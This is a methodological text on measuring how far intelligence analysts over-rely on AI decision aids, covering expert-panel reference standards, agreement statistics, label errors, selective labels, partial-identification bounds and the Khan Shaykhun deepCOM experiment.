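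The researcher first has to decide whether the panel will judge what happened or what the evidence supported at the time. If a president has dismissed the head of the army, for example, a panel asked "Was there a plot?" should see everything that has emerged since. A panel asked "What did the reporting available on 3 May support?" should see only that reporting, because knowing what happened later would bias its answer, as Fischhoff's hindsight experiments showed. A study of both questions therefore needs two panels.

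### Running the panel

The work has six steps:

1. Choose panellists who know the subject but had no part in the original assessments, the aid or the design of the study.
2. Give them all the same file, without the aid's output or the analysts' answers.
3. Have each panellist work alone and record a verdict, a probability and the main reasons. Allow "cannot be decided" as a verdict.
4. Measure how far these first verdicts agree.
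5. Have the panel discuss the cases on which it disagreed, plus a random sample of those on which it agreed, and record second verdicts.
6. Keep both sets of verdicts, including the disagreements, and score the analysts against each.

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies and found that most panels had two or three members. They consider this low for cases that are difficult by definition, and suggest an odd number if the panel will vote. For the dismissed general, a panel might include a specialist on the country, one on its army and one on deception.

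Adding panellists won't make up for poor evidence. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) describes a simulation in which panels of two, three or ten experts used the results of four imperfect tests to judge whether patients had a disease. Researchers then used the panels' verdicts to measure the accuracy of a fifth test. On average, larger panels did not reduce the bias in these measurements, but better evidence did. In one scenario with ten experts, the fifth test actually detected 75 percent of cases but appeared to detect only 59 percent. A researcher who can afford either more panellists or a search for later reporting should usually choose the search.

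Hiding the aid's output from the panel prevents what medical researchers call incorporation bias. If the panel sees that the aid gave an attack a 70 percent chance, its own verdict may move towards 70 percent, which would make the aid look more accurate than it is. But 18 percent of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed showed the panel the result of the test they were evaluating. One argument for doing so is that the result is evidence, and the panel may make more mistakes without it. With an intelligence aid, the researcher can often avoid this problem by giving the panel the intercepts that the aid used, but not its conclusion. If that is impossible, the panel can give one verdict before seeing the aid's output and another afterwards. Bertens and colleagues found two studies that did this.

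An aid can also influence the panel through the case files. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of an app for urgent care, three family doctors reviewed cases without knowing which group each came from or what the treating doctor had diagnosed. But their files included the app's summary of each patient's medical history. If that summary left out a symptom, the treating doctor and the panel could both miss it. A panel judging analysts who used an AI summariser should read the original reports.

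Discussion can correct misreadings, but it also produces agreement for other reasons. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected brain disease, first alone and then in a consensus meeting. Average agreement rose from 52 to 94 percent, but their confidence did not. Because the meeting was meant to produce agreement, the 94 percent figure is little evidence that the diagnoses were right. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that "strong personalities" can sway such meetings, which is a particular risk if one panellist outranks the others.

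Panels often discuss only the cases on which they disagreed, so unanimous mistakes escape review. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a partial remedy. Five emergency doctors read heart traces without seeing the AI system's output. A cardiologist then decided the cases where the doctors had reached no majority and reviewed a random sample of those the majority had considered negative.

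Forcing experts to give a yes-or-no verdict hides their uncertainty. Suppose a panel thinks the aid has a 60 percent chance of being right in each of ten cases. A yes-or-no vote would label the aid's advice correct in all ten, although it is probably wrong in about four. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) found in simulations that such forced choices distort estimates of a test's accuracy. Yet only about 5 percent of the studies in Kellerhuis and colleagues' review recorded how certain the experts were.

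If the panel is judging what the evidence supported, "cannot be decided" is itself a verdict, like "cannot tell" in an invented scenario, but if the panel is standing in for the outcome, it means the label is missing. Kellerhuis and colleagues advise against dropping undecided cases, because that would remove the hardest ones and make the aid look too accurate. Suppose a panel can't decide 20 of 200 disagreement cases, and analysts followed the aid in 13 of those 20. In the other 180 cases, the aid was wrong 54 times, and analysts followed it in 16 of those. Depending on the truth in the undecided cases, the over-reliance rate could be from 26 to 43 percent, and a study should report that range.

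Readers can judge a panel only if they know how it worked. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) list 20 things researchers should report about a panel. When they checked 30 published studies, they found that an average of 33 percent of this information was missing.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two panellists can agree very often without agreeing about anything difficult. Suppose each reviews 100 buildings and calls 10 of them weapons sites. They both say yes to 4 and no to 84, so they agree on 88 percent. But two people who each picked 10 buildings at random would agree on 82 percent on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

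kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the panellists had each said yes to half the buildings and still agreed on 88 percent, kappa would have been 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. A study should therefore report kappa together with the raw agreement and how often each panellist said yes.

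Kappa can also be imprecise. With 100 buildings, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.33 runs from about 0 to 0.7. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two panellists, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing verdicts and numerical estimates. When panellists give probabilities, the average gap between their estimates is easier to interpret. A panel whose estimates typically differ by 30 percentage points can't show whether an analyst should have moved from 40 to 55 percent.

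Panellists should also be consistent in their own verdicts. The researcher can test this by giving them a tenth of the cases again a month later, in a different order. If a panellist reverses a fifth of those verdicts, the panel's disagreements may come more from carelessness than from real differences of view.

### Estimating each panellist's error rate

A simple majority vote treats every panellist as equally reliable. The Dawid-Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each one is without knowing any of the correct answers. On yes-or-no questions it works like this:

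1. Take the majority verdict as a first guess at each answer.
2. Compare each panellist with those guesses to estimate two error rates: how often they say no when the answer is yes, and how often they say yes when it is no.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of "yes" in each case, giving more weight to panellists who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the figures stop changing.

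Suppose the method estimates that one panellist is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and that the correct answer is yes in half of all cases. The first panellist says yes to a new case and the other two say no. The odds that yes is correct are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 4, which is a probability of 80 percent, even though the majority said no.

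The method assumes that panellists make their errors independently, given the correct answer. If the two weaker panellists trained in the same office and make the same mistakes, their agreement will count as evidence of accuracy, and the third may get too little weight. A researcher can't detect this with a panel of three, because the frequencies of the eight possible patterns of yes-or-no verdicts are just enough to estimate the six error rates and the share of cases in which the answer is yes. With five panellists, a researcher can check whether some pairs agree more often than the model predicts. The method also needs many cases, and most of the panellists must do better than chance.

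The aid should not be one of the judges in this calculation. If it shares mistakes with the panellists, the method will overestimate the aid's accuracy, and that estimate will then help determine the labels used to score the aid's advice.

### The Khan Shaykhun experiment

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, had seven experts supply the answers for a test of an AI tool. The test was about the release of sarin gas that killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The US, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while the Syrian, Russian and Iranian governments said a conventional bomb had hit an insurgent store or factory.

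The participants were soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. The researchers recruited 30 and excluded one for technical reasons, which left 14 with the AI tool and 15 without it. Everyone had the same 50 news articles, all containing the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing and a third did not cover it.

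The tool, called deepCOM, answered questions in ordinary language with references to the articles. It also summarised the articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The control group had a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Participants spent 25 minutes answering 21 factual and analytical items, citing at least one source for each. They then had 5 minutes to rate how likely various statements were, on a five-point scale, and how confident they were in their ratings.

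The experts worked without the AI functions or a time limit, and took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. Their answers became the marking scheme for the first part, and their average ratings became the standard for the second. Nitzl and colleagues call this the "ground truth".

Participants with the AI tool scored over six and a half points higher on the first part. The tool helped most with short factual questions, such as how many people had been injured. The groups did not differ measurably on questions that required longer arguments. The AI group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts' overall. For example, almost all the experts rated it highly unlikely that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the control group's average rating was only "unlikely". The groups were about equally confident.

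Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is good evidence that the tool helped soldiers get closer to the experts' answers in half an hour. For a question about what an article said, matching careful experts is probably close to being correct. But the experts read the same 50 articles as the soldiers, so anything misleading in those articles could have misled everyone about who released the gas. The marking scheme also capped scores at the experts' level, and Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge that the AI group may have done better than the experts on some items without the scores showing it.

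Scoring participants against the experts' average can reward a poor answer when the experts disagree. If three of seven experts choose "very likely" and four choose "very unlikely", their average falls near the middle of the scale. A participant who chooses the middle option then gets the best score for an answer that none of the experts gave.

The experiment can't measure reliance, because the researchers did not record participants' first answers or compare their answers with what the tool told them. The AI group may have done better by accepting good answers from the tool or by finding the right articles faster. Participants who copied everything from the tool could have scored as well as those who checked it.

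Two trick questions came closest to testing over-reliance. One asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "None". The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and a correct answer was "Nothing". The AI search got both wrong. According to Nitzl and colleagues, the language model always finds some passage that could answer the question. They do not report how many participants accepted those answers. Logging what each person saw would have given them up to 28 chances to observe someone accepting or rejecting wrong advice. A future study could include a dozen such questions and record each participant's first answer to each one.

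### Do experts report the evidence or their own opinion?

A panellist asked to say what a report or a file supports may give a personal opinion instead. The best data on this problem come from a study with a different aim. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested whether US intelligence reports were as accurate as the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market, where analysts trade shares in possible answers and the price serves as a probability.

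The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts to turn them into numbers. For each of 99 questions based on 41 reports, at least one of the five gave a personal forecast, read the report, and then estimated the probability it implied. Those inferred probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports.

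Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that the study had largely measured the five readers. Their personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with their inferences from the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also made more accurate inferences, and their average Brier scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.98. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's (0.194 against 0.188), but their inferences were less accurate (0.252).

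Both correlations overstate the problem. The 0.98 comes from only five people, who read different sets of reports, so a reader with easy questions would have done well on both measures. Two forecasts of the same events would also be correlated anyway, so some of the 0.52 is to be expected. A researcher can separate this from the effect of readers' own opinions by comparing one reader's inferences with another reader's personal forecasts, since neither could have influenced the other. In these data that correlation averages 0.26, against 0.43 when both figures come from the same reader. The readers' opinions therefore did affect what they saw in the reports, but much less than one would infer from the 0.52.

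Stastny and Lehner's own test supports this. They checked how often a reader's inference fell on the same side of the average inference as the reader's personal forecast. It did so 61 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for unbiased readers. They considered this a small effect. Mandel is right, though, that asking for the personal forecast first was bound to make that forecast harder to set aside.

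The vagueness of the reports may matter more than the bias for a reliance study. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' inferences differed by at least 50 percentage points. No panel can reliably recover an estimate from wording that vague, so analysts in the study should give numbers. Panellists should judge what the evidence supports before the researcher asks for their own forecasts. The researcher can then use those forecasts to run the same comparison across panellists.

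Readers could also revise their forecasts after reading each report, so the data include a small study of reliance. In 153 cases they moved towards the probability they thought the report implied, which improved their accuracy in only 72. In 37 cases they moved away from it, which improved their accuracy in 32. Stastny and Lehner suggest that these readers may have learned something from a report's analysis while rejecting its forecast. The readers also knew about events since the report came out, which could explain some of the improvement. Either way, a panel that treated the report's forecast as the right answer would have marked most of those 32 good decisions as mistakes.

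### How random label errors change the results

Even a careful panel will get some cases wrong. In the example with 200 disagreement cases, the aid was right in 140 and wrong in 60. Analysts followed it in 112 of the cases where it was right and 18 of the cases where it was wrong. Suppose a panel labels these cases and gets a random 10 percent of them wrong.

The panel will then judge the aid wrong in 68 cases, made up of 54 of the 60 in which it was wrong and 14 in which it was right. The analysts followed the aid in about 16.2 of the 54 and 11.2 of the 14, a total of 27.4. The measured over-reliance rate is therefore 27.4 ÷ 68, or 40 percent, but the true rate is 30 percent.

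The measured rate of following correct advice changes much less. The panel labels the aid right in 132 cases, and the analysts followed it in 102.6 of them, or 78 percent, which is close to the true rate of 80 percent. The over-reliance rate is distorted more because wrong advice is rarer, so mislabeled cases make up about a fifth of the "wrong advice" group but only a twentieth of the other. A more accurate aid would make this distortion worse.

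A researcher who knows the error rate can undo this. For cases in which analysts followed the aid, and separately for those in which they rejected it:

true number of wrong recommendations = (number labelled wrong − *e* × all cases in the group) ÷ (1 − 2*e*)

Here *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. For the 130 cases in which analysts followed the aid, this gives (27.4 − 13) ÷ 0.8, or 18. For the other 70 it gives 42, so the over-reliance rate returns to 30 percent. But the result depends heavily on *e*. If the researcher assumes that 5 percent of labels are wrong, the corrected rate is 36 percent, and at 15 percent it is 21 percent. Agreement between panellists isn't a good way to estimate *e*, because they can all make the same mistake.

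### When the panel shares the aid's mistakes

Now suppose the panel again gets 20 labels wrong, but all in cases where the aid was wrong too, because an adversary's forged orders fooled both. The analysts' first answers disagreed with the aid's in these cases, so those answers were right. After seeing the advice, the analysts switch to the aid's answer in 12 cases and keep their own in 8. The panel labels the aid right in all 20.

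| | Correct labels | 20 random errors | 20 errors shared with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| Correct advice followed | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| Final answers marked correct | 77% | 72% | 79% |

Random errors make the analysts look worse than they are. Shared errors halve the apparent over-reliance rate, because the panel counts 12 cases of over-reliance as good judgment. The panel also counts the 8 analysts' decisions to stick with their own judgments as under-reliance. No one could detect the problem from the panel's records, because its members may all agree.

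The results could then lead an agency to make its analysts worse. Suppose it trains them to spot forgeries, and they now reject the aid's advice in all 20 cases. Their true accuracy rises from 77 to 83 percent, but their score from the panel falls from 79 to 73, so the agency would probably cancel the training.

Shared errors can also distort comparisons between aids. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which researchers compared two medical tests against an imperfect standard. The estimated difference in accuracy was often nearly right, and was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's errors and the other's were not. If a developer trains one aid on an agency's past reports and another on different material, a panel from that agency may therefore prefer the first because it makes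 the same mistakes as the panel.

Training on experts' labels creates the same risk. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had performed well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them in practice. Lebovitz and colleagues explain that the labels captured the experts' conclusions, which were often uncertain, but not the practical methods experts use to deal with uncertainty. A doctor may order another scan or ask a colleague, and an analyst may question a source's handler. A panel that only reads a file can't do these things. It should at least be able to request further documents, as long as every panellist then receives them.

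The most useful protection is to give the panel evidence that neither the aid nor the analysts had, such as a later confession or an inspection report. This works when the panel's judgment is used in place of the unknown outcome, but not when the panel is judging what the file supported. Panellists from another agency or an allied country may notice problems that colleagues would miss.

A researcher can check for shared errors by mixing in resolved cases whose outcomes the panel does not know. If the panel mislabels 5 percent of cases in which the aid was right and 30 percent of those in which it was wrong, the errors are not random and the formula above doesn't apply. This check needs many cases, because forty resolved disagreements with this aid would include only about 12 in which it was wrong, too few to estimate the panel's error rate on such cases very precisely.

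### Language models as panellists

A language model can read every file in a study in an afternoon, while experts need four hours for one case, but how well it would replace them probably depends on the question. *Somewhere Between Tool and Teammate* (Moeller, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that used public documents to code 56 variables for each of 15 mass-casualty incidents. The researchers propose that such systems are more reliable when the documents state the relevant information clearly and when a variable is observable and needs little interpretation. If so, a model could check whether a report mentions a phone call, but would be less reliable at judging whether a president feared a plot.

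Moeller and colleagues judge their system partly by how well it matches human experts, so their evaluation has the same problems as expert labels. Agreement with experts on 15 incidents also can't show how a model would handle disputed cases involving hostile deception, where an agency would most want an expert panel.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 suggest specific ways a model might fail as a judge. The search tool in the Khan Shaykhun experiment produced an answer when the right answer was "nothing", so a similar model might seldom return "cannot be decided". In KierstonBench, several models treated gun ownership or a criminal record as evidence of guilt. If the aid and the judge share this tendency, the judge will approve the aid's mistake. A model's training data may also include how a past case ended, and Li and colleagues found that telling models to ignore later events only partly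 works.

High overall agreement can hide such failures. Suppose a model labels the 200 disagreement cases and matches a reliable human panel in 180 of them, or 90 percent. It may have matched the panel in 136 of the 140 cases where the aid was right but only 44 of the 60 where the aid was wrong. In the other 16, the model would have labeled wrong advice as right. A researcher should therefore report the model's agreement with the panel separately for advice the panel considered right and advice it considered wrong.

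A safer use of a model is to search each file for evidence the panellists overlooked, after they have recorded their first verdicts. The model should come from a different developer than the aid and should not see the aid's output. The panellists can then check any passage it cites and change their verdicts if they were wrong. The researcher should run this search on every case. If the model reviewed only the cases in which analysts had rejected the aid, the panel would correct its mistakes in those cases but not in the others.

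## Correcting for judgments that never resolve

Panels spend hours on each case, so many researchers will score only the judgments that resolve. Whether readers can trust the result depends on how many judgments are left out and how they differ from those scored. The best records of omitted judgments come from Canada, where Mandel and Barnes counted every judgment in their set of reports, including those they could not score.

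| Stage | Judgments left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 | 100% |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 60% |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 | 50% |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | 40% |
| Forecasts scored | 1,514 | 39% |

Mandel and Barnes removed the most judgments at the first stage, when they excluded 1,566 conditional forecasts and explanations. They also excluded 372 forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to turn into numbers, and 381 that had ambiguous outcomes. They dropped the last 48 because teams had made them or some background data were missing.

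Two experts from outside the analysts' division coded the outcomes. They coded separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both coded, and agreed on 90 percent of those 50. With so few shared forecasts, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent.

### What the Canadian checks cover

The 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, far better than the 0.25 an analyst would get by always answering 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes then tested whether leaving out the difficult cases had made the analysts seem more accurate than they were.

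For the first check, they put the ambiguous cases back. They coded the outcome as 0.25 if the evidence suggested the event had not happened, 0.75 if it suggested it had, and 0.5 if they could not tell. The average score rose to 0.090, which is still very good. But this coding limits how wrong a forecast can appear. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.16 when the outcome is coded 0.5, but would score 0.81 if the event had not happened. The published averages imply that the ambiguous forecasts scored about 0.15. If those forecasts had been no better than coin tosses, the overall average would have been about 0.11.

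For the second check, Mandel and Barnes treated the vaguely worded forecasts as forecasts of 50 percent, and the average score was 0.097. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so this check shows how much vague wording worsens the score but not whether the analysts had been right.

Neither check includes the conditional forecasts and explanations, which made up 40 percent of all judgments. Mandel and Barnes concluded that case selection did not produce their results. That conclusion is reasonable for unconditional forecasts, but the study has no evidence about how well the same analysts explained events or judged what would follow from a policy.

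Other work on Canadian forecasts found similar accuracy and similar gaps. Mandel, Barnes and Richards's government report, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2014), covered 1,422 forecasts, all chosen because information about their outcomes was available. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes began with 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them. When they assigned 50 percent to the other 1,609, the full set still did much better than various guessing strategies. Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) reviewed about a decade of this research. They found that forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not the analysts had used numbers, and that accuracy drops substantially if readers interpret the verbal terms for themselves.

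In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published with the first study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) question what the study's scores represent. They point out that 59 percent of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96 percent less than a year. Experts in Tetlock's earlier research had done much worse, but often on questions five or more years ahead. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many were easy, and the coders rated their difficulty only after the outcomes were known. Tetlock and Mellers add that researchers do not yet know how to define the wider population of questions that such a set is meant to represent.

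A simple check for doubtful cases is to calculate every result with and without them. In the comparison of US intelligence reports with a prediction market, 28 of the 99 questions were "fuzzy". According to Mandel (2019), leaving them out changed the market's Brier score only from 0.188 to 0.195. However, experts had settled all the fuzzy questions, so the result is weak evidence about questions that nobody can settle.

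### When missing outcomes bias a reliance score

Suppose analysts receive wrong advice in 100 disagreement cases and follow it in 30, so the over-reliance rate is 30 percent. If half of these cases resolve, and whether a case resolves doesn't depend on whether the analysts followed the advice, the researcher will see that they followed it in about 15 of 50 cases, which is still 30 percent. The rate stays the same even if cases of correct advice resolve much more often.

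Whether a judgment resolves can vary with the aid's accuracy without biasing the over-reliance rate. The rate becomes biased when resolution also varies with how readily analysts follow wrong advice. Suppose analysts follow wrong advice in 30 cases and reject it in 70, a true rate of 30 percent. If 40 percent of the followed cases and 60 percent of the rejected ones resolve, the researcher will see 12 followed and 42 rejected, a rate of 22 percent. This bias can arise even if the aid is equally accurate in resolved and unresolved cases.

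Other measures are more easily biased by unresolved judgments. Suppose the aid is right in 100 of its disagreements with analysts and wrong in another 100, and that 80 percent of the first group resolve but only 40 percent of the second. Among resolved cases, the aid will appear right in 67 percent of disagreements, when the true figure is 50 percent. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that analysts should follow it more.

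Resolution and reliance can vary together because both depend on the kind of question. Questions about the distant future resolve less often during a study, and analysts who have little evidence about them may rely more on the aid. The analyst's decision can also determine whether anyone learns the correct answer.

### Lessons from medical tests and bail decisions

Suppose an aid flags 100 sites as weapons stores after analysts have judged them harmless. The analysts accept 40 of the flags and reject 60. Their agency inspects 36 of the 40 sites with accepted flags and finds 9 harmless. It inspects only 6 of the 60 sites with rejected flags and finds 4 harmless. Among the inspected sites, the aid was wrong 13 times and analysts followed it in 9 of those cases, an apparent over-reliance rate of 69 percent.

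Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors order a biopsy mainly for patients whose scan looks abnormal, so researchers learn the true condition of few patients whose scan looked normal. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that groups patients by test result and assumes that, within each group, the patients without a biopsy resemble those with one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients:

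- Of 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Applying the same proportion to all 100 gives 67 with the disease.
- Of 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Applying the same proportion to all 400 gives 50.

The scan seems to detect 50 out of 55 cases, or 91 percent. After the correction, the estimate falls to 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

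For the weapons sites, the two groups are the 40 sites whose flags were accepted and the 60 whose flags were rejected. A quarter of the inspected sites in the accepted group were harmless, which implies 10 harmless sites in that group. Two-thirds of the inspected sites in the rejected group were harmless, which implies another 40. The corrected over-reliance rate is the accepted group's share of all 50 harmless sites, 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent, which is less than a third of the apparent rate.

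This correction can depend on very few cases. In the medical example, the corrected detection rate would have been 87 percent if the biopsies had found the disease in one patient with a normal scan, and 77 percent if they had found it in two. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had their condition verified, and found that its estimates were about as precise as those from a fully verified study of 100. Chance variation in the six weapons-site inspections alone means the true over-reliance rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 43 percent.

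Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26 percent had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

Researchers who study algorithms call the same difficulty the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where courts see only what released defendants do. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) could check an AI system's predictions about approved applicants for small loans, because the lender's records showed whether they repaid. When the system favoured a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

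Standard corrections often fail in these settings. The decision-maker may have used information that the records omit, such as a defendant's manner in court or a source's tone of voice. Some kinds of case may also never resolve, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. If the agency had inspected none of the 60 sites whose flags analysts rejected, the Begg and Greenes method could not have produced an estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features and that every kind of case has some chance of resolving. Without these assumptions, it gives ranges.

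### A worked example with 400 disagreement cases

Suppose analysts and an aid disagree on 400 yes-or-no questions, and only 160 resolve. The aid was wrong in 40 of the 160, and analysts followed it in 8 of those 40, so the over-reliance rate among resolved cases is 20 percent. In the 240 unresolved cases, the researcher knows that analysts followed the aid 150 times and rejected it 90 times, but doesn't know in which cases the aid was right.

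The researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit these records:

- The rate is lowest if the aid was right in all 150 unresolved cases in which analysts followed it and wrong in all 90 in which they rejected it. It is then 8 ÷ (40 + 90), or about 6 percent.
- The rate is highest if the aid was wrong in all 150 and right in all 90. It is then (8 + 150) ÷ (40 + 150), or about 83 percent.

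The economist Charles Manski developed the general theory of such bounds. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he recommends first working out what the data show without any assumptions about the missing cases, then adding assumptions to see how far each narrows the range. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible answers.

In this example, a researcher might assume that analysts followed wrong advice in the unresolved cases no more often than they followed correct advice. They would then have followed at most 62.5 percent (150 ÷ 240) of the wrong advice in those cases, and the upper limit for the whole set falls from 83 to 56 percent. The researcher might also assume that analysts followed wrong advice at least as often in unresolved cases as in resolved ones, because they had less evidence of their own. This assumption raises the lower limit from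 6 to 20 percent.

A range of 20 to 56 percent is far more useful than one of 6 to 83 percent, but it depends on both assumptions being true. The first would fail if an adversary had planted evidence that supported the aid's mistakes, because analysts might then find the wrong advice more convincing than the correct advice.

### Reweighting by time horizon

The researcher can get a single estimate by using what is known about each question. Suppose 150 of the 400 questions had short horizons and 250 had long ones.

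| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All disagreement cases | 150 | 250 |
| Resolved | 120 | 40 |
| Aid wrong, among resolved | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong advice followed, among resolved | 3 | 5 |
| Over-reliance rate, among resolved | 12.5% | 31% |
| Weight for each resolved case | 150 ÷ 120 = 1.25 | 250 ÷ 40 = 6.25 |

Long-horizon questions make up 63 percent of the full set but only 25 percent of the resolved cases, so the unweighted rate of 20 percent mostly reflects the short-horizon questions, on which analysts did better. The weights restore the original proportions. Each resolved short-horizon case stands for 1.25 cases, and each resolved long-horizon case for 6.25:

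- Wrong advice: 24 × 1.25 + 16 × 6.25 = 130
- Wrong advice followed: 3 × 1.25 + 5 × 6.25 = 35

The reweighted over-reliance rate is 35 ÷ 130, or about 27 percent. Its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, roughly 9 to 45 percent, because most of the estimate depends on 16 long-horizon cases. If analysts had followed the aid in one more of those 16, the estimate would have been 32 percent. We therefore cannot conclude from these data that the true rate is above the original 20 percent.

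The estimate also assumes that, among questions with the same horizon, resolved and unresolved cases are similar in how often the aid was wrong and how often analysts followed its wrong advice. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It allows cases to differ greatly between horizons. The confidence interval does not reflect uncertainty about whether the assumption holds.

The assumption could easily fail. The long-horizon questions that resolved may have been about elections and budgets, and the unresolved ones about programmes that governments were hiding. Suppose the aid was wrong in 60 percent of the 210 unresolved long-horizon cases and analysts followed the wrong advice half the time. If the assumption still held for the short-horizon questions, the true over-reliance rate would be about 42 percent.

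Manski notes that data cannot refute an assumption that outcomes are missing at random, because the evidence against it would be in the missing outcomes. But the researcher can test part of the assumption used here, because the researcher knows for every case whether analysts followed the aid. If they followed it much more often in the unresolved long-horizon cases than in the resolved ones, the two groups are not alike. The researcher can then group cases by whether analysts followed the advice as well as by horizon, as in the weapons-site example. Grouping by subject or signs of deception may also help, but with 16 cases of wrong advice, more than one or two extra divisions would leave some groups almost empty.

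Reporting only the 27 percent would be what Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls "incredible certitude", an exact answer that depends on unsupported assumptions. A study should also report the range of 6 to 83 percent, the narrower range, and the assumptions behind each figure.

### Investigating a random sample of unresolved cases

More data would reduce the need for assumptions. Some judgments lack an outcome only because nobody has looked for it, so the researcher could choose 60 of the 240 unresolved cases at random and pay someone to investigate them thoroughly.

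Suppose the investigator settles 45 of the 60 cases and finds that the aid was wrong in 17. Analysts had followed it in 6 of those 17. Each sampled case represents four unresolved cases, so these results represent 68 cases of wrong advice, 24 of which analysts followed. The 15 unsettled cases represent 60. If analysts followed the aid in 9 of the 15, that represents 36 cases in which they followed it and 24 in which they rejected it.

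Adding the 40 original cases of wrong advice gives a lower limit of 32 ÷ (108 + 24), or 24 percent, and an upper limit of (32 + 36) ÷ (108 + 36), or 47 percent. Chance variation in the sample would widen this range somewhat, but the researcher no longer has to assume that cases with the same horizon are alike.

The random choice is essential because an investigator who picked the cases that looked easiest to settle would probably pick those most like the resolved cases.

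### Warnings that prevent the event

In the border case, nobody knew whether the reinforcements had prevented an attack. Although such a case looks resolved, a coder who records the aid's warning as wrong is guessing at the missing outcome.

In the example of 400 cases, suppose 4 of the 8 cases of apparent over-reliance were warnings that led to reinforcements. If all 4 were false alarms, the over-reliance rate among resolved cases is 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent. If all 4 prevented an attack, the aid was right and the rate is 4 ÷ 36, or 11 percent. Dropping these cases also gives 11 percent, so it amounts to assuming the most favourable answer. Reweighting can't fix this, because officials seldom act on a warning that the analyst has rejected, so the outcome is hidden mainly when the analyst follows the aid's advice.

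Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) discuss this "paradox of warning" in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* and propose that independent raters judge whether each forecast clearly affected events, may have affected them or clearly did not. Researchers could then compare accuracy across the three groups, or adjust for the ratings statistically. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of the paradox in their data on ten reports, since stated probabilities roughly matched how often events occurred. But eight of the ten reports came from commercial publishers, whose forecasts are less likely than a classified warning to prompt troop movements.

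For the ratings to be useful in a reliance study, the raters should not know whether the analyst followed the aid. They should also have access to the ministry's records, because an outsider may not know that reinforcements arrived or why.

A randomised experiment can avoid the need to guess what would have happened in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that if researchers randomly choose the cases in which a person sees the AI's advice, they can measure how much the advice changes the error rate, even though they can't measure the error rate itself.

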